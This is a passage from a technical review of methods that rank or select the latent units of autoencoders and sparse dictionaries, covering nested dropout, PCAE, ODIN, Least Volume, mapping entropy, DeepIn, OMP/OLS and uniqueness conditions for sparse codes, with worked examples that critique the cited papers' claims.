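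In *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows*, Bekasov and Murray (2020) found that ordering the units can worsen a model's fit to the data. They used a normalizing flow, an invertible network that has as many units as inputs and assigns a probability density to every image, and trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images padded to 1,024 pixels. Nested dropout greatly improved reconstructions from fewer than 250 units, but the log-likelihood of the test images was about 4% worse. To their surprise, all four alternative settings they tried gave a better likelihood than their first choice, so the 4% is a rough figure. All but one of the results were still slightly worse than the ordinary flow.

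Pham, Ladjal and Newson (2020), in *PCAAE*, train the units in stages. They train an autoencoder with a single unit, freeze its encoder, discard the decoder, and train a second unit with a new decoder. They repeat this for each further unit. A penalty on the covariance between the new unit and the earlier ones discourages it from encoding the same information. They describe the units as statistically independent, which is too strong, because uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. For example, a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its own square. They prove no theorem about the order of the units.

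*PCAE* describes a different method, despite the similar name. All units are trained together, with a penalty that multiplies each unit's variance by a weight that increases along the code, so a large variance adds the least penalty in the first units. The paper includes a proof that this gives the PCA order when the encoder only rotates the data. A nonlinear encoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking its activations, so the objective also pushes distances between codes to match distances along the surface on which the data lie. A second theorem shows that the variance penalty doesn't distort these distances as long as its weights stay below 2. This theorem assumes that a map preserving the distances exists, but there is none for a sphere, for example.

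Schreiber and colleagues' network, ODIN, orders its units by reconstruction instead of variance. They sum E1 to Ek with equal weights, using one decoder that receives zeros in place of the missing units. They also penalize the squared inner product between the activations of each pair of units. Without this penalty, the objective is deterministic nested dropout with equal probabilities, although they cite neither Rippel and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues.

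Schreiber and colleagues' linear theorem is less new than it looks, because Oftadeh and colleagues had already analysed the equally weighted loss in 2020, as Bao and colleagues note. Schreiber and colleagues prove their version for an encoder and decoder that share weights, and find that the ordered principal directions minimize the loss, up to sign. This minimizer is correct, but their formula for the minimum loss is wrong. In the four-input example, it gives 76, which is the squared size that the two prefixes capture, while the error they leave is 4. Schreiber and colleagues also show that adding the penalty on overlapping activations to the ordinary reconstruction error finds the right axes but does not determine their order.

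*PCAE* compares the three approaches, using a prefix-loss autoencoder that resembles ODIN without the overlap penalty. Two of the data sets consist of computer-generated shapes with a known number of varying factors, four in dSprites and five in 3DShapes. Each network had 16 units, and the comparison counts how many are needed to reach 99% of the total importance. The last column gives the training time on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

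| Training method | Units for dSprites (4 factors) | Units for 3DShapes (5 factors) | Training time on CelebA (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance order with distances preserved (*PCAE*) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Summed prefix losses | 7.4 | 6.2 | 15.0 |
| Training in stages | 15.6 | 14.4 | 33.1 |

The staged network spread its information over nearly all the units, although an ordering is meant to concentrate it in a few. The comparison isn't quite even, because *PCAE* measures importance by variance and the other two use a separate relevance score. The gap in training time is easier to interpret. Summed prefix losses require a separate reconstruction for every prefix, so each training step takes more computation as the code gets longer.

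### Does the order recur across runs?

Schreiber and colleagues tested this most directly by retraining ODIN and its competitors on the point cloud, the handwritten digits and the diamond spectra described earlier. On the point cloud, where all the networks in the main comparison were linear, ODIN found the three PCA directions in the right order in all seven runs. The variational autoencoder found three similar directions, but their order changed from run to run. POLCA-Net, another variance-based method, came close to the first two directions but missed the third.

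The theorem predicts this, but even a linear network can fall short in practice. Bekasov and Murray fitted linear flows to a similar cloud from ten different starting points. With one parameterization of the matrix, nested dropout matched PCA's two-unit error of 0.003 every time. With another, which includes a random reordering fixed at the start, the error averaged 0.008 and varied noticeably between runs.

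Schreiber and colleagues tested nonlinear networks of seven units on the digits. ODIN's reconstruction error was 0.036 with one unit, 0.027 with two, 0.021 with three and 0.015 with five, which nearly matched the full network. Its error curves were almost identical across all ten runs. The ordinary autoencoder's curves were irregular and differed between runs, but its decoder had never trained on codes with units set to zero. Refitting a decoder for each prefix, as OLS does, would have been a fairer test.

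They also report that units with the same number matched across ODIN runs with a correlation above 0.999. For each unit, they summed the training images, weighting each by the unit's activation, and compared these sums rather than the activations themselves. The sums capture only the linear relation between a unit and the pixels, so two units whose activations differ in a way that is uncorrelated with every pixel would have the same sum. The result is good evidence that the linear part of each unit recurs across runs, but it doesn't test the nonlinear part, which PCA couldn't have supplied.

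Ordering the units seems to have reduced ODIN's accuracy very little here. Schreiber and colleagues mostly plot the errors instead of listing them, but they describe only POLCA-Net as slightly worse than the others when all seven units are on.

The diamond spectra are the most convincing case because the comparison there uses activations. In all ten runs, ODIN's first unit followed the overall brightness of the spectrum and its second followed the temperature. The first three units explained more than 90% of the variance in temperature in nine runs, while the ordinary autoencoder needed an average of 4.5 of its five units to do the same. The later ODIN units had weaker correlations that varied between runs.

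As with OLS, the order depends on how one prepares the data. When Schreiber and colleagues subtracted each spectrum's mean before training, temperature moved from the second unit to the first. Brightness had ranked higher only because it accounts for more squared error, although the experimenters wanted to measure temperature. Anyone who inspects only the first few units assumes that the variation they care about is also large.

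### What the ordered units were shown to mean

For evidence of what units mean, these studies rely mainly on correlations with known attributes and on latent traversals, which are series of decoded images in which one unit changes while the others stay fixed. None of the studies had people or an automated system describe a unit and then predict its activity on new inputs.

Pham and colleagues report that, for images of ellipses, their first unit had a correlation of 0.97 with the area of the ellipse, and the other two had correlations close to zero. In an ordinary autoencoder, two of the three units correlated with the area, at 0.51 and 0.64. Without the covariance penalty, more than one unit in their model controlled the area.

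Faces were harder because training directly on face images gave very blurry results. The researchers instead applied the method to the input of an existing image generator, and only in the neighbourhood of one starting face. They used commercial classifiers to label the generated images. The first unit correlated at 0.70 with hair colour, the second at 0.80 with head pose and the third at 0.56 with gender. The ordinary autoencoder had a unit with a slightly higher correlation with gender, 0.58, but a second unit reached 0.49, so gender was less concentrated in a single unit.

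The third unit also shows that names based on traversals can be unreliable. Pham and colleagues describe it as gender in a figure caption and as hair thickness in the text. Either description might be right, or the unit may mix the two. Testing it on new faces that varied gender and hair thickness separately could have settled the question.

*PCAE* treats smoothness as a sign of interpretability, meaning that equal steps between two codes should change the decoded image by equal amounts. Smoothness is reasonable to want, but it is a property of the whole code, and a smooth code can still consist of units that nobody can describe. Finding exactly four units for four factors also doesn't show that each unit tracks one factor, and *PCAE* includes no test of that.

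For the digits, Schreiber and colleagues list among their criteria whether experts can describe what the units capture, but they report no study with experts. They test one description numerically, that the first ODIN unit separates 1s from 2s. On held-out images, this unit put a random 1 and a random 2 in the correct order 99.4% of the time. The figure was 97.9% for the first PCA component and 96.4% for the first unit of the ordinary autoencoder, so the gain over much simpler codes is small. They based their descriptions of later units, such as the slant of a 1 or the curl at the bottom of a 2, on looking at images sorted by activation.

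Their best test of a description used new measurements of the diamond sensor. If the first unit tracks overall brightness, changing the laser power at a fixed temperature should change that unit's value but barely change the temperature unit's. They collected such data and ran them through the network trained on the temperature series. As predicted, the brightness unit responded strongly and the others only weakly. They show this in plots without giving effect sizes, but the experiment tested a prediction on inputs from outside the training data, which the digit and face examples did not do.

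The evidence that the other unit encodes temperature is weaker. The temperature rose continuously while the spectra were recorded, so a unit that tracked slow drift in the equipment would also have correlated with temperature. The laser experiment kept the temperature fixed, so it can't distinguish temperature from drift. Repeating the measurements while the diamond cools would help, because drift that continues in one direction would keep doing so as the temperature fell.

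## What a ranking stops guaranteeing in a deep nonlinear network

When PCA ranks the units of a linear network, their shares of the variance add up to the total, each unit stands for one direction in the data, and the data determine those directions up to sign as long as no two have the same variance. Schreiber and colleagues note that autoencoders are no longer equivalent to PCA once their activations are nonlinear. Any of these properties can then fail while the others hold, even when the reconstruction error is low.

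### When contributions stop adding up

Suppose a decoder outputs the product of two units, z1z2. Each unit is either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The target is also z1z2, so the reconstruction is perfect. If we ablate unit 1 by setting it to its mean, 0, the output becomes 0 on every input and the explained share drops from 1 to 0. Ablating unit 2 instead has the same effect.

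How much each unit contributes depends on the score. A leave-one-out score is the share lost when one ablates a unit and keeps all the others. A prefix score is the share gained when one adds a unit to those before it, as in nested dropout. The Shapley score, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages this gain over every order in which the units could enter. If v(S) is the share that the units in S explain, the Shapley score of unit 1 in a two-unit code is

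½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)].

A code with the opposite problem to the product has a target of 1 or −1, two units that are both copies of the target, and a decoder that outputs the sign of their sum. Either unit alone is then enough to recover the target.

| Score | Product: unit 1 | Product: unit 2 | Copies: unit 1 | Copies: unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
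| Prefix, unit 1 first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

For PCA units all these scores agree, so it doesn't matter which one a study reports. Here the leave-one-out scores add up to 2 for the product and 0 for the copies. The prefix scores add up to 1, but which unit gets the credit depends on the order. Like PCA's shares, Shapley scores add up to 1 and don't depend on the order. But they are identical for the two codes, even though you can safely delete one of the copies and can't delete either unit of the product. Studies that report Shapley scores should therefore list the leave-one-out scores too. Exact Shapley scores for 20 units also require the explained share of about a million subsets, so in larger codes people have to estimate them from a sample of orders.

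OLS fails to detect that the target is the product of the two units. On the four inputs, unit 1 is (1, 1, −1, −1), unit 2 is (1, −1, 1, −1) and the target is (1, −1, −1, 1). Both units are orthogonal to the target and to each other, so both get an error reduction ratio of 0, and the residual is 1. An auditor can at least see from the large residual that a linear read-out is the wrong tool.

The replacement value also matters. Neither unit is ever 0 in normal use, so setting one to 0 gives the decoder a code it never met in training, and a real network could output almost anything there. If the unit's activation is instead taken from another input chosen at random, the output is correct half the time and has the wrong sign the other half. The squared error is then 0 or 4, with an average of 2, twice the squared size of the target. The same ablation therefore gives an error of 100% or 200%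 of the target's squared size, depending on the replacement value, which a report can easily omit.

### Several quantities in one unit

Ranking by reconstruction favors units that carry more information, and a flexible network can encode more than one quantity in a single number. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.37 and 0.82 gives 0.3872, and a decoder can recover both quantities by reading alternate digits. A unit with this activation contains all the information needed for reconstruction, so no other unit can add to it. It would be an ideal first unit under both nested dropout and ODIN.

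But it is nearly unreadable. A rise from 0.3872 to 0.3882 means the first quantity has gone from 0.37 to 0.38, while a rise from 0.3872 to 0.3972 means the first quantity hasn't changed and the second has gone from 0.82 to 0.92.

Ordinary networks can't implement this exact scheme because they are continuous. The activation 0.3999 decodes to 0.39 and 0.99, while 0.4000 decodes to 0.40 and 0.00, so a change of 0.0001 moves one output by 0.99. Even a continuous approximation this steep would be hard to learn. *Compressing Latent Space via Least Volume* (Chen and Fuge, 2024) proves a more general limit. If the encoder and decoder are continuous and the reconstruction is exact, the codes form a stretched and bent copy of the data, with no tears and no merged points. A surface therefore can't collapse into a line, and two freely varying quantities need at least two units.

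The limit applies only to exact decoding, which real networks don't achieve. If a small error is acceptable, a smooth decoder can also pack two quantities. The limit also has little bearing on a finite training set, because 60,000 separate points don't form a surface that has to be preserved and could all lie along a line.

The two quantities can be represented as a position in a square with sides of length 1. As the activation rises from 0 to 1, the decoder's output follows a path that crosses the square back and forth five times, at heights 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The encoder assigns each position the code of the nearest point on the path. If all positions are equally likely, the average squared error is about 0.0033, or 2% of the total variance. A unit that carried one quantity perfectly and ignored the other would leave 50% of the variance unexplained, so squared error strongly favours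 the packed unit.

Noise limits how many levels a unit can distinguish, but it has to be fairly large to keep the unit from packing two quantities into those levels. The path is 5.8 times as long as a side of the square, so it magnifies any error in the activation by that factor. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about (5.8 × 0.01)² = 0.0034 to the squared error, and the packed unit still explains about 96% of the variance. As the noise grows, the optimal number of crossings falls. By the same rough calculation, even two crossings stop being worthwhile when the standard deviation reaches about 0.11, or a ninth of the unit's range.

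A continuous encoder can't follow the lawnmower scheme perfectly. Neighbouring positions just above and just below height 0.2 have codes that are far apart, so between them the encoder must pass through all the intermediate codes, and the network reconstructs some inputs there badly. Choosing a different path doesn't avoid this, because any continuous one-unit code gives the same value to some pair of opposite points on the edge of the square. Such points are at least 1 apart, so the decoder must miss one of them by at least 0.5. The badly reconstructed strip can be very thin, though, so it adds little to the average error that training minimises.

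Chen and Fuge expect something similar in trained autoencoders. They suggest that a nonlinear decoder with fewer units may lower its error by curling its output surface to pass through more of the data. How often this happens is an empirical question. The units in Tyagi and colleagues' networks were almost linear, which allows little curling, but ranking units does not guarantee that they will be almost linear.

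### Why the data don't fix the units

A nonlinear decoder can undo far more than the linear mixing described earlier. Chen and Fuge point out that applying any continuous map with a continuous inverse to the code gives an equally good code, if the encoder can also apply the map and the decoder can undo it. More expressive networks therefore have more equivalent codes.

Ranking the units doesn't remove this freedom. Suppose the slant and thickness of a pen stroke are independent, each with mean zero, and that unit 1 is the slant and unit 2 the thickness. Replace unit 2 with thickness × e^slant. A decoder that receives both units can divide by e^slant to recover the thickness, and a decoder that receives only unit 1 is unaffected. Every term of the reconstruction loss therefore stays the same in the version of ODIN that Schreiber and colleagues describe with a separate decoder for each prefix.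 (They preferred a single shared decoder, which has far fewer parameters and reconstructed about as well in informal comparisons.) The penalty on overlapping activations doesn't prevent the change either, because the two units are still uncorrelated. But a person who reads unit 2 as thickness will overestimate how far a stroke is from the average thickness when it leans one way, and underestimate it when it leans the other way.

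One could require the units to be statistically independent, which is a much stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent factors from a linear mixture, up to order and scale, if at most one of them has a Gaussian distribution. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that independence does not identify the factors in this way when the mixture is nonlinear.

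Their construction resembles Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. It replaces the first measured variable with its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then replaces each later variable with its scaled rank among cases that have the same values of all the earlier variables. For continuous data, the resulting variables are independent, whatever produced the data.

For example, let slant and thickness be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and start the construction from their sum t. When t is at most 1, the two new units are

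y1 = t²/2 and y2 = slant/t,

and a mirrored formula covers larger sums. A stroke with slant 0.2 and thickness 0.6 has the code (0.32, 0.25). One can recover the original values exactly, since y1 gives t = 0.8 and y2 then gives a slant of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Both new units are uniform, and they are independent of each other. They pass every test of independence that the original pair passes, yet y1 tracks slant plus thickness, the same uninformative mixture as in the linear example.

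Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) examined the problem in variational autoencoders in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A disentangled code has a separate unit for each factor that produced the data. They proved that, for two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one maps mix every factor into every unit without changing the joint distribution of the code. Such a map can be built by stretching each factor until it follows a standard Gaussian distribution, rotating the result, and undoing the stretching. Rotating independent standard Gaussians leaves their distribution unchanged, so the rotation can't be detected from the distribution of the code or of the data.

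They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. This matters for auditing because it suggests that the problem the theorem identifies in principle also arises in ordinary practice. Separate runs can still produce similar codes. The independent noise in a variational autoencoder penalises some mixtures, as Rolínek and colleagues found, and ODIN's leading units on the diamond spectra recurred across runs. But such regularities come from the training procedure and the architecture, so anyone who relies on one has to check that it holds in their setting.

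Researchers have responded by adding assumptions. One approach uses an auxiliary variable, such as the writer of each digit or the time of a recording. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors each have variance 1 for one writer, but variances 4 and 1 for another. The covariance of their sum and difference equals the difference between the variances, which is 0 for the first writer and 3 for the second. The sum and difference are therefore independent for the first writer but correlated for the second, so comparing writers reveals that they are mixtures. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. They require the factors to be independent given the auxiliary variable, the decoder to be one-to-one, and the auxiliary variable to take enough values that affect the factors differently. Ten factors whose means and variances both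 vary require at least 21 values. Under these conditions, the units are unique up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each one.

Restricting the decoder to preserve small distances also helps. Two equivalent codes can then differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift, at least when the codes fill a connected region. This reduces the problem to the linear one, where independence is enough to identify non-Gaussian factors. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) proved a result of this kind in *When Is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* The distance term in *PCAE* also favors decoders that preserve distances, but this is a strong assumption because equal changes in a factor don't change most images by equal amounts.

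A third response assumes sparsity, in the sense that each factor affects only some of the measurements. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, require at least two measurements for each factor that depend on that factor alone. This is plausible for a questionnaire with several questions on one topic. It is much less plausible for the pixels of a digit, nearly all of which depend on both slant and thickness. (Uniqueness results for sparse dictionaries assume a different kind of sparsity, with few units active on each input.)

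These assumptions all concern how the data were generated, and a good reconstruction can't confirm them. An auditor needs to know which assumption the study makes, and what evidence supports it, before treating the units as anything other than one arbitrary choice among many.

### Ranking by spread with Least Volume

Chen and Fuge's Least Volume method ranks units by their standard deviations σ1, …, σk. During training, it penalises the product of these deviations, which is proportional to the volume of a box around the codes. Making one side of the box very short greatly reduces the volume, so the penalty pushes the data into as few units as possible.

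Penalising the product of the standard deviations works better than penalising their sum because it favours flat codes over curled ones. Suppose one set of codes forms three quarters of a circle of radius 1, and another forms a straight line of the same length along one axis. The standard deviations add up to roughly 1.33 for the arc and 1.36 for the line, so penalising the sum slightly favours the arc. Their product is about 0.43 for the arc and 0 for the line. Chen and Fuge add a small constant to each standard deviation and take the geometric mean, because the plain product gives almost no training signal once several units have nearly stopped varying.

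Without another constraint, the encoder could shrink all the activations and the decoder could magnify them again. The method therefore caps the decoder's Lipschitz constant K, which is the most its output can change per unit change in the code. When the network is linear, the minimisation is exact and K = 1, the method recovers the PCA directions, and the standard deviations give their order.

For nonlinear decoders, Chen and Fuge prove a bound on the damage from pruning. Fixing a set of units at their means raises the average reconstruction error, measured as a distance, by at most

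K × √(sum of σi² over the pruned units).

With K = 1, pruning units with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 adds at most 0.5 to the reconstruction error. This guarantee holds for deep networks, and an auditor can use it without knowing anything about the decoder except K. It limits how much a unit that barely varies can affect the reconstruction, but a unit that varies a lot may still have no effect.

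To measure importance directly, Chen and Fuge generalise PCA's explained variance to explained reconstruction. A set of units scores the rise in error from pruning that set, divided by the rise from pruning all units. This is a leave-one-out score, so it has the weakness described above. In the product example, using squared error, each unit scores 1 and so do both together. In the copies example, each scores 0 and both together score 1. Chen and Fuge acknowledge that the scores aren't additive in nonlinear models. Since additivity was the main reason to use squared error, they switch to ordinary distance.

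They compared the volume penalty with three other sparsity penalties on synthetic images of coloured circles, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, with codes of 50, 128 and 2,048 units. At reasonable reconstruction quality, the volume penalty needed the fewest units. The correlation between a unit's standard deviation and its explained reconstruction was close to 1 for every penalty except one based on Student's t-distribution, although the order wasn't perfect. A high correlation is weaker evidence of a correct ranking when most units are nearly constant, because the gap between active and inactive units can produce it even if the active units are in the wrong order.

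Removing the cap on the decoder left the correlation high, but removing the penalty on the code made the order much rougher. With the cap but no penalty, the activations of the main units on the synthetic images had standard deviations between 2,472 and 6,048. No two of these images can be more than about 55 apart, so spreads this large don't measure how much the images vary.

The circles varied in exactly five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness and hue. Chen and Fuge could therefore have tested whether each surviving unit tracked one of them, but they don't report such a test. They recommend always reporting the tolerated reconstruction error, since the number of surviving units depends on it.

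### Selecting groups by mapping entropy

If units' contributions aren't additive, it may make more sense to score groups of units than single units. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) does this with mapping entropy, a measure physicists developed for simplifying models of large molecules. The measure uses only the activations, not labels or a decoder.

The calculation first reduces each activation to its sign, so that every input produces a pattern of pluses and minuses, and counts how often each pattern φ occurs. This gives a frequency p(φ). Keeping only some units merges the patterns that agree on those units. One then shares out the total frequency of each merged group evenly among its patterns, which gives a reconstructed frequency q(φ), and calculates

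mapping entropy = sum over φ of p(φ) log(p(φ)/q(φ)).

The best group of a given size is the one with the lowest mapping entropy. Suppose two units produce the patterns ++, +−, −+ and −− with frequencies 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25. Keeping only unit 1 merges the first two patterns and assigns each a reconstructed frequency of 0.25, which gives a mapping entropy of about 0.096 using natural logarithms. Keeping only unit 2 gives about 0.051, so the method keeps unit 2.

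Mapping entropy measures how well one can rebuild the table of hidden-pattern frequencies. Mele and colleagues describe a low value as preserving the ability to tell the patterns apart, but the value can be low without that ability. In the product example, all four patterns have a frequency of 0.25, so sharing the frequencies evenly rebuilds the table exactly. The mapping entropy is therefore zero if one keeps either unit, and also if one keeps neither and cannot identify any input.

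This affects their main controlled test, which used "student" networks whose hidden units were exact copies of the units of a smaller "teacher" network. With two teacher units and ten student units, the best pair contained one copy of each teacher unit. With five teacher units and 25 student units, the best group of five did the same. The correct pair appears to win because the sign-pattern frequencies in a finite sample are slightly uneven, even though the result looks like a clean recovery of the minimal set. The teacher units are independent and positive half the time, so their sign patterns are equally common in the long run. If frequencies are calculated only over the patterns that occur, which seems to be the procedure, two copies of the same unit would also score zero with unlimited data.

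The result is also fragile in their experiments. When the copies were slightly inexact, both units in the best pair came from the same teacher group. Students trained on the task came close to the exact copies, but a balanced selection required four of the ten units in the smaller network and 15 of the 25 in the larger one. Mele and colleagues interpret the number of extra units as a measure of how much the copies still varied.

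In another experiment, a network with 30 hidden units learned to distinguish two kinds of artificial signal, and its units split evenly into two types. Localised units had large weights on a few neighbouring inputs, and oscillatory units had weights that alternated in sign across the whole input. Either type alone could separate the signals. Early in training, the best groups of every size consisted almost entirely of localised units. Late in training, the best very small groups were still localised, but the best groups of about ten or more units were entirely oscillatory.

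No single ranking can express this, because the best three units in a ranked list are also among the best twelve, whereas here the two groups have almost no members in common. An exhaustive-style survey of groups of 15 confirmed that the change wasn't an accident of the search, since the lowest values lay at the two extremes, in groups made up almost wholly of one type. An inspector would describe the code as localised after looking at only the top few units, but as oscillatory after looking at a dozen.

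When Mele and colleagues deleted all other units, the selected groups usually classified better than random groups of the same size, particularly when fewer than half of the units remained. This held for the artificial signals and for distinguishing shifted images of the digits 1 and 7. For the signals, the researchers had to readjust the output threshold after pruning, because accuracy would otherwise have fallen to about 50%. They compared the method only with random groups and left out criteria that use labels or gradients. Ranking by variance uses neither, so it would have been a fair comparison. All the networks had one hidden layer of at most 30 units, so the results don't yet show that the search works on the hidden layers of a large autoencoder.

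### What the selection-consistency theorem recovers

*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) proves selection consistency for a method called DeepIn, meaning that the probability of picking the right variables approaches 1 as the data grow. Such a theorem for deep networks would resolve many of the problems described so far, but this one guarantees the recovery of less than the term suggests.

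DeepIn predicts an outcome Y from d input variables X with a network of the form g(BX), where B is a d × d matrix and g is a deep network. Each row of B defines a weighted sum of the inputs, which the paper calls a representation. Each column holds the weights of one input variable. Training penalises the weights of g and also the lengths of B's rows and columns, which pushes whole rows and columns to zero. The number of nonzero rows is then the number of representations, and the nonzero columns show which variables the network uses.

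The theorem states that, with probability approaching 1, the fitted numbers of nonzero rows, nonzero columns and nonzero weights in g equal those of the smallest network that approximates the true function as well as the full network can. Matching these counts does not determine which representations a fit finds, so two fits could each find five and have none in common.

The conditions are demanding. The true function must be smooth, and the penalties must lie in a range that depends on how well the network can approximate it. Every genuine row, column and weight must exceed a threshold that grows with the size of the minimal network. Tan and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming a few strong effects when real effects are often weak, but their own guarantee also needs a minimum strength. Any superfluous parts that remain in the fitted network must be large enough for the penalty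 to outweigh what they add to the fit. The theorem does allow the number of input variables to grow exponentially with the sample size. However, it describes the exact minimum of the training objective, while in practice Tan and colleagues use gradient descent, set small rows, columns and weights to zero, and tune the penalties one after another.

The rows of B can also be mixed without changing the model's function, because g can undo any invertible mixture of them. Tan and colleagues recognise this and add normalising conditions before they test individual variables. Each row must have length 1 and a positive first nonzero entry, the rows must be independent, and the singular values must be positive and decreasing. These conditions don't seem to make the rows unique. With two inputs, the pair (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the pair (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both satisfy them, and a flexible g can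 express the same function from either pair. Tan and colleagues cite a uniqueness result for additive models, in which g is a sum of functions that each take one representation, but their general model doesn't restrict g in this way.

If a variable's column is zero, it stays zero after any invertible mixing of the rows. The set of variables the network uses is therefore much better defined than the individual representations it builds from them.

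The experiments fit this distinction. In one simulation with five true representations, the average estimate over 50 repetitions was between 4.3 and 5.3, depending on how strongly the inputs were correlated. On real data, even the number of representations, which is all the theorem guarantees about them, varied considerably from run to run. Over ten repetitions on MNIST, DeepIn kept an average of 457 pixels with a standard deviation of about 4, but 332 representations with a standard deviation of about 63. On gene-expression data from 295 people in an Alzheimer's study, it kept an average of 138 representations with a standard deviation of 46.

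## Sparse coding: selecting a few units for each input

The methods so far rank or select units once for the whole data set, whereas sparse coding selects a few units for each input. The latent code can have many more units than the input has dimensions, but a person explaining a single input only has to examine the few units selected for it.

The decoder is linear. It consists of a dictionary D, whose columns d1, …, dn are the atoms, and it rebuilds an input x as the weighted sum z1d1 + … + zndn. Each unit has one atom, and its activation is the weight on that atom. For a given dictionary, the sparse coding problem is to minimise

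‖x − Dz‖² with at most k nonzero activations in z.

To learn the dictionary as well, algorithms typically alternate between finding codes for fixed atoms and improving the atoms for fixed codes. Even with the atoms fixed, solving for the codes exactly is hard because, as with OLS, there are too many subsets to test them all.

### Three greedy rules

Matching pursuit is the simplest shortcut. As Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, it starts with the whole input as the residual and selects the atom with the largest inner product with it. The atoms have length 1, so that inner product becomes the unit's activation. The algorithm then subtracts the atom's contribution from the residual and repeats on what remains.

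Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) selects atoms by the same rule, but after each selection it refits the weights of all the chosen atoms by least squares. OLS also refits the weights, but it selects the atom that would leave the smallest residual after refitting. This is the same OLS that ranks trained units, except that the target is now a single input, the columns are atoms, and the algorithm runs again for every input.

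An example with the input (6, 1, 0.5) and three atoms shows the difference. All the rules select the first atom, which leaves the residual (0, 1, 0.5).

| Atom | Inner product with the input | Second-step score, OMP | Second-step score, OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 6 | chosen | chosen |
| (0.9, 0.436, 0) | 5.84 | 0.44 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

OMP takes the third atom next and leaves a squared residual of 1, while OLS takes the second atom and leaves 0.25. Most of the second atom overlaps with the first, and only (0, 0.436, 0) is new. OMP scores this remainder at its actual length, whereas OLS first rescales it to length 1. *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Orthogonal Least Squares* (2016) identifies this normalising factor as the only difference between the two selection rules. When the atoms are nearly orthogonal, the factor is close to 1 and the rules mostly agree.

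OLS chooses better than OMP but needs more computation. At each step, OMP solves one least-squares problem, while OLS solves one for every atom not yet chosen, as Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011) point out in *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares*.

Plain matching pursuit can also reintroduce overlap with atoms it has already used. At the third step, after selecting the first and third atoms, it gives the second atom an activation of 0.44, which leaves a residual of (−0.39, 0.81, 0). This residual overlaps with the first atom again, although the algorithm had already removed everything along that atom. OMP would have refitted all three weights and rebuilt the input exactly.

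A greedy code can also change abruptly after a small change in the input. If the last number in the input falls from 0.5 to 0.43, OMP selects the second atom instead of the third, and its two-unit code changes from (6, 0, 0.5) to (3.94, 2.29, 0). The first unit's activation falls by about 34%, even though the input changed only along an atom orthogonal to that unit's own. An auditor comparing two similar inputs could easily mistake such a jump for a meaningful difference between them.

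Soussen and colleagues prove that OMP and OLS share a sufficient condition for finding the right k atoms in at most k steps when there is no noise. When each wrong atom is approximated as well as possible by a weighted sum of the right ones, the absolute weights must add up to less than 1. The earlier example, in which a unit (1, 1, 1) beat the two units that together rebuild (1, 1, 0), violates this condition. Once (1, 1, 1) is scaled to length 1, its best approximation has a weight of 0.58 on each of the other two units, for a total of 1.15.

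When the condition fails, some dictionaries contain sets of atoms that OMP never recovers, whatever their weights. OLS has no such sets, but in simulations by Soussen and colleagues, neither algorithm was better in every case.

### When a sparse code is unique

If a dictionary's spark is greater than 2k, no input can have two different codes with at most k active units each. The spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, meaning a set in which one atom is a weighted sum of the others. If two such codes rebuilt the same input, the decoder would map their difference to zero. That difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some set of at most 2k atoms would be linearly dependent, and the spark would be at most 2k. Conversely, if the spark is 2k or less, some input has two such codes.

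Three atoms in a plane, no two of them parallel, have a spark of 3. Their one-unit codes are unique, but their two-unit codes are not, because any two of the atoms can rebuild every point in the plane.

Calculating the spark of a large dictionary takes far too long, so people use the coherence μ instead, which is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms. If a set of s atoms is dependent, the one with the largest weight in the combination must be cancelled by the other s − 1, each of which overlaps with it by at most μ. So (s − 1)μ is at least 1, and codes with k active units are unique whenever

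μ(2k − 1) < 1.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a weaker condition, μ(k − 1) < 1 in this notation. It can't guarantee uniqueness, because for k = 1 the condition becomes 0 < 1, which holds even if two atoms are identical.

The dictionaries that researchers now train cannot meet the correct coherence condition. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses 65,536 atoms, with about 40 active per input, for the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. With 40 active units, the condition requires a coherence below 1/79, or about 0.013. But by the Welch bound, any 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.020. The codes may still be unique, because low coherence is sufficient for uniqueness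 but not necessary. Atoms in general position would have a spark of 2,305, and uniqueness requires only a spark above 80.

A bigger obstacle is that these results assume each input is exactly a sum of at most k atoms. With 40 active units, Bussmann and colleagues' reconstructions explained 70–72% of the variance. When that much variance is left unexplained, very different codes may fit an input almost equally well.

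The spark condition also assumes that the dictionary is known. When the dictionary is learned, the data determine the atoms only if they contain enough different combinations to separate them. For example, if two atoms are always active together in equal amounts, a single atom along their sum can replace both without any loss, whatever the properties of the true dictionary.

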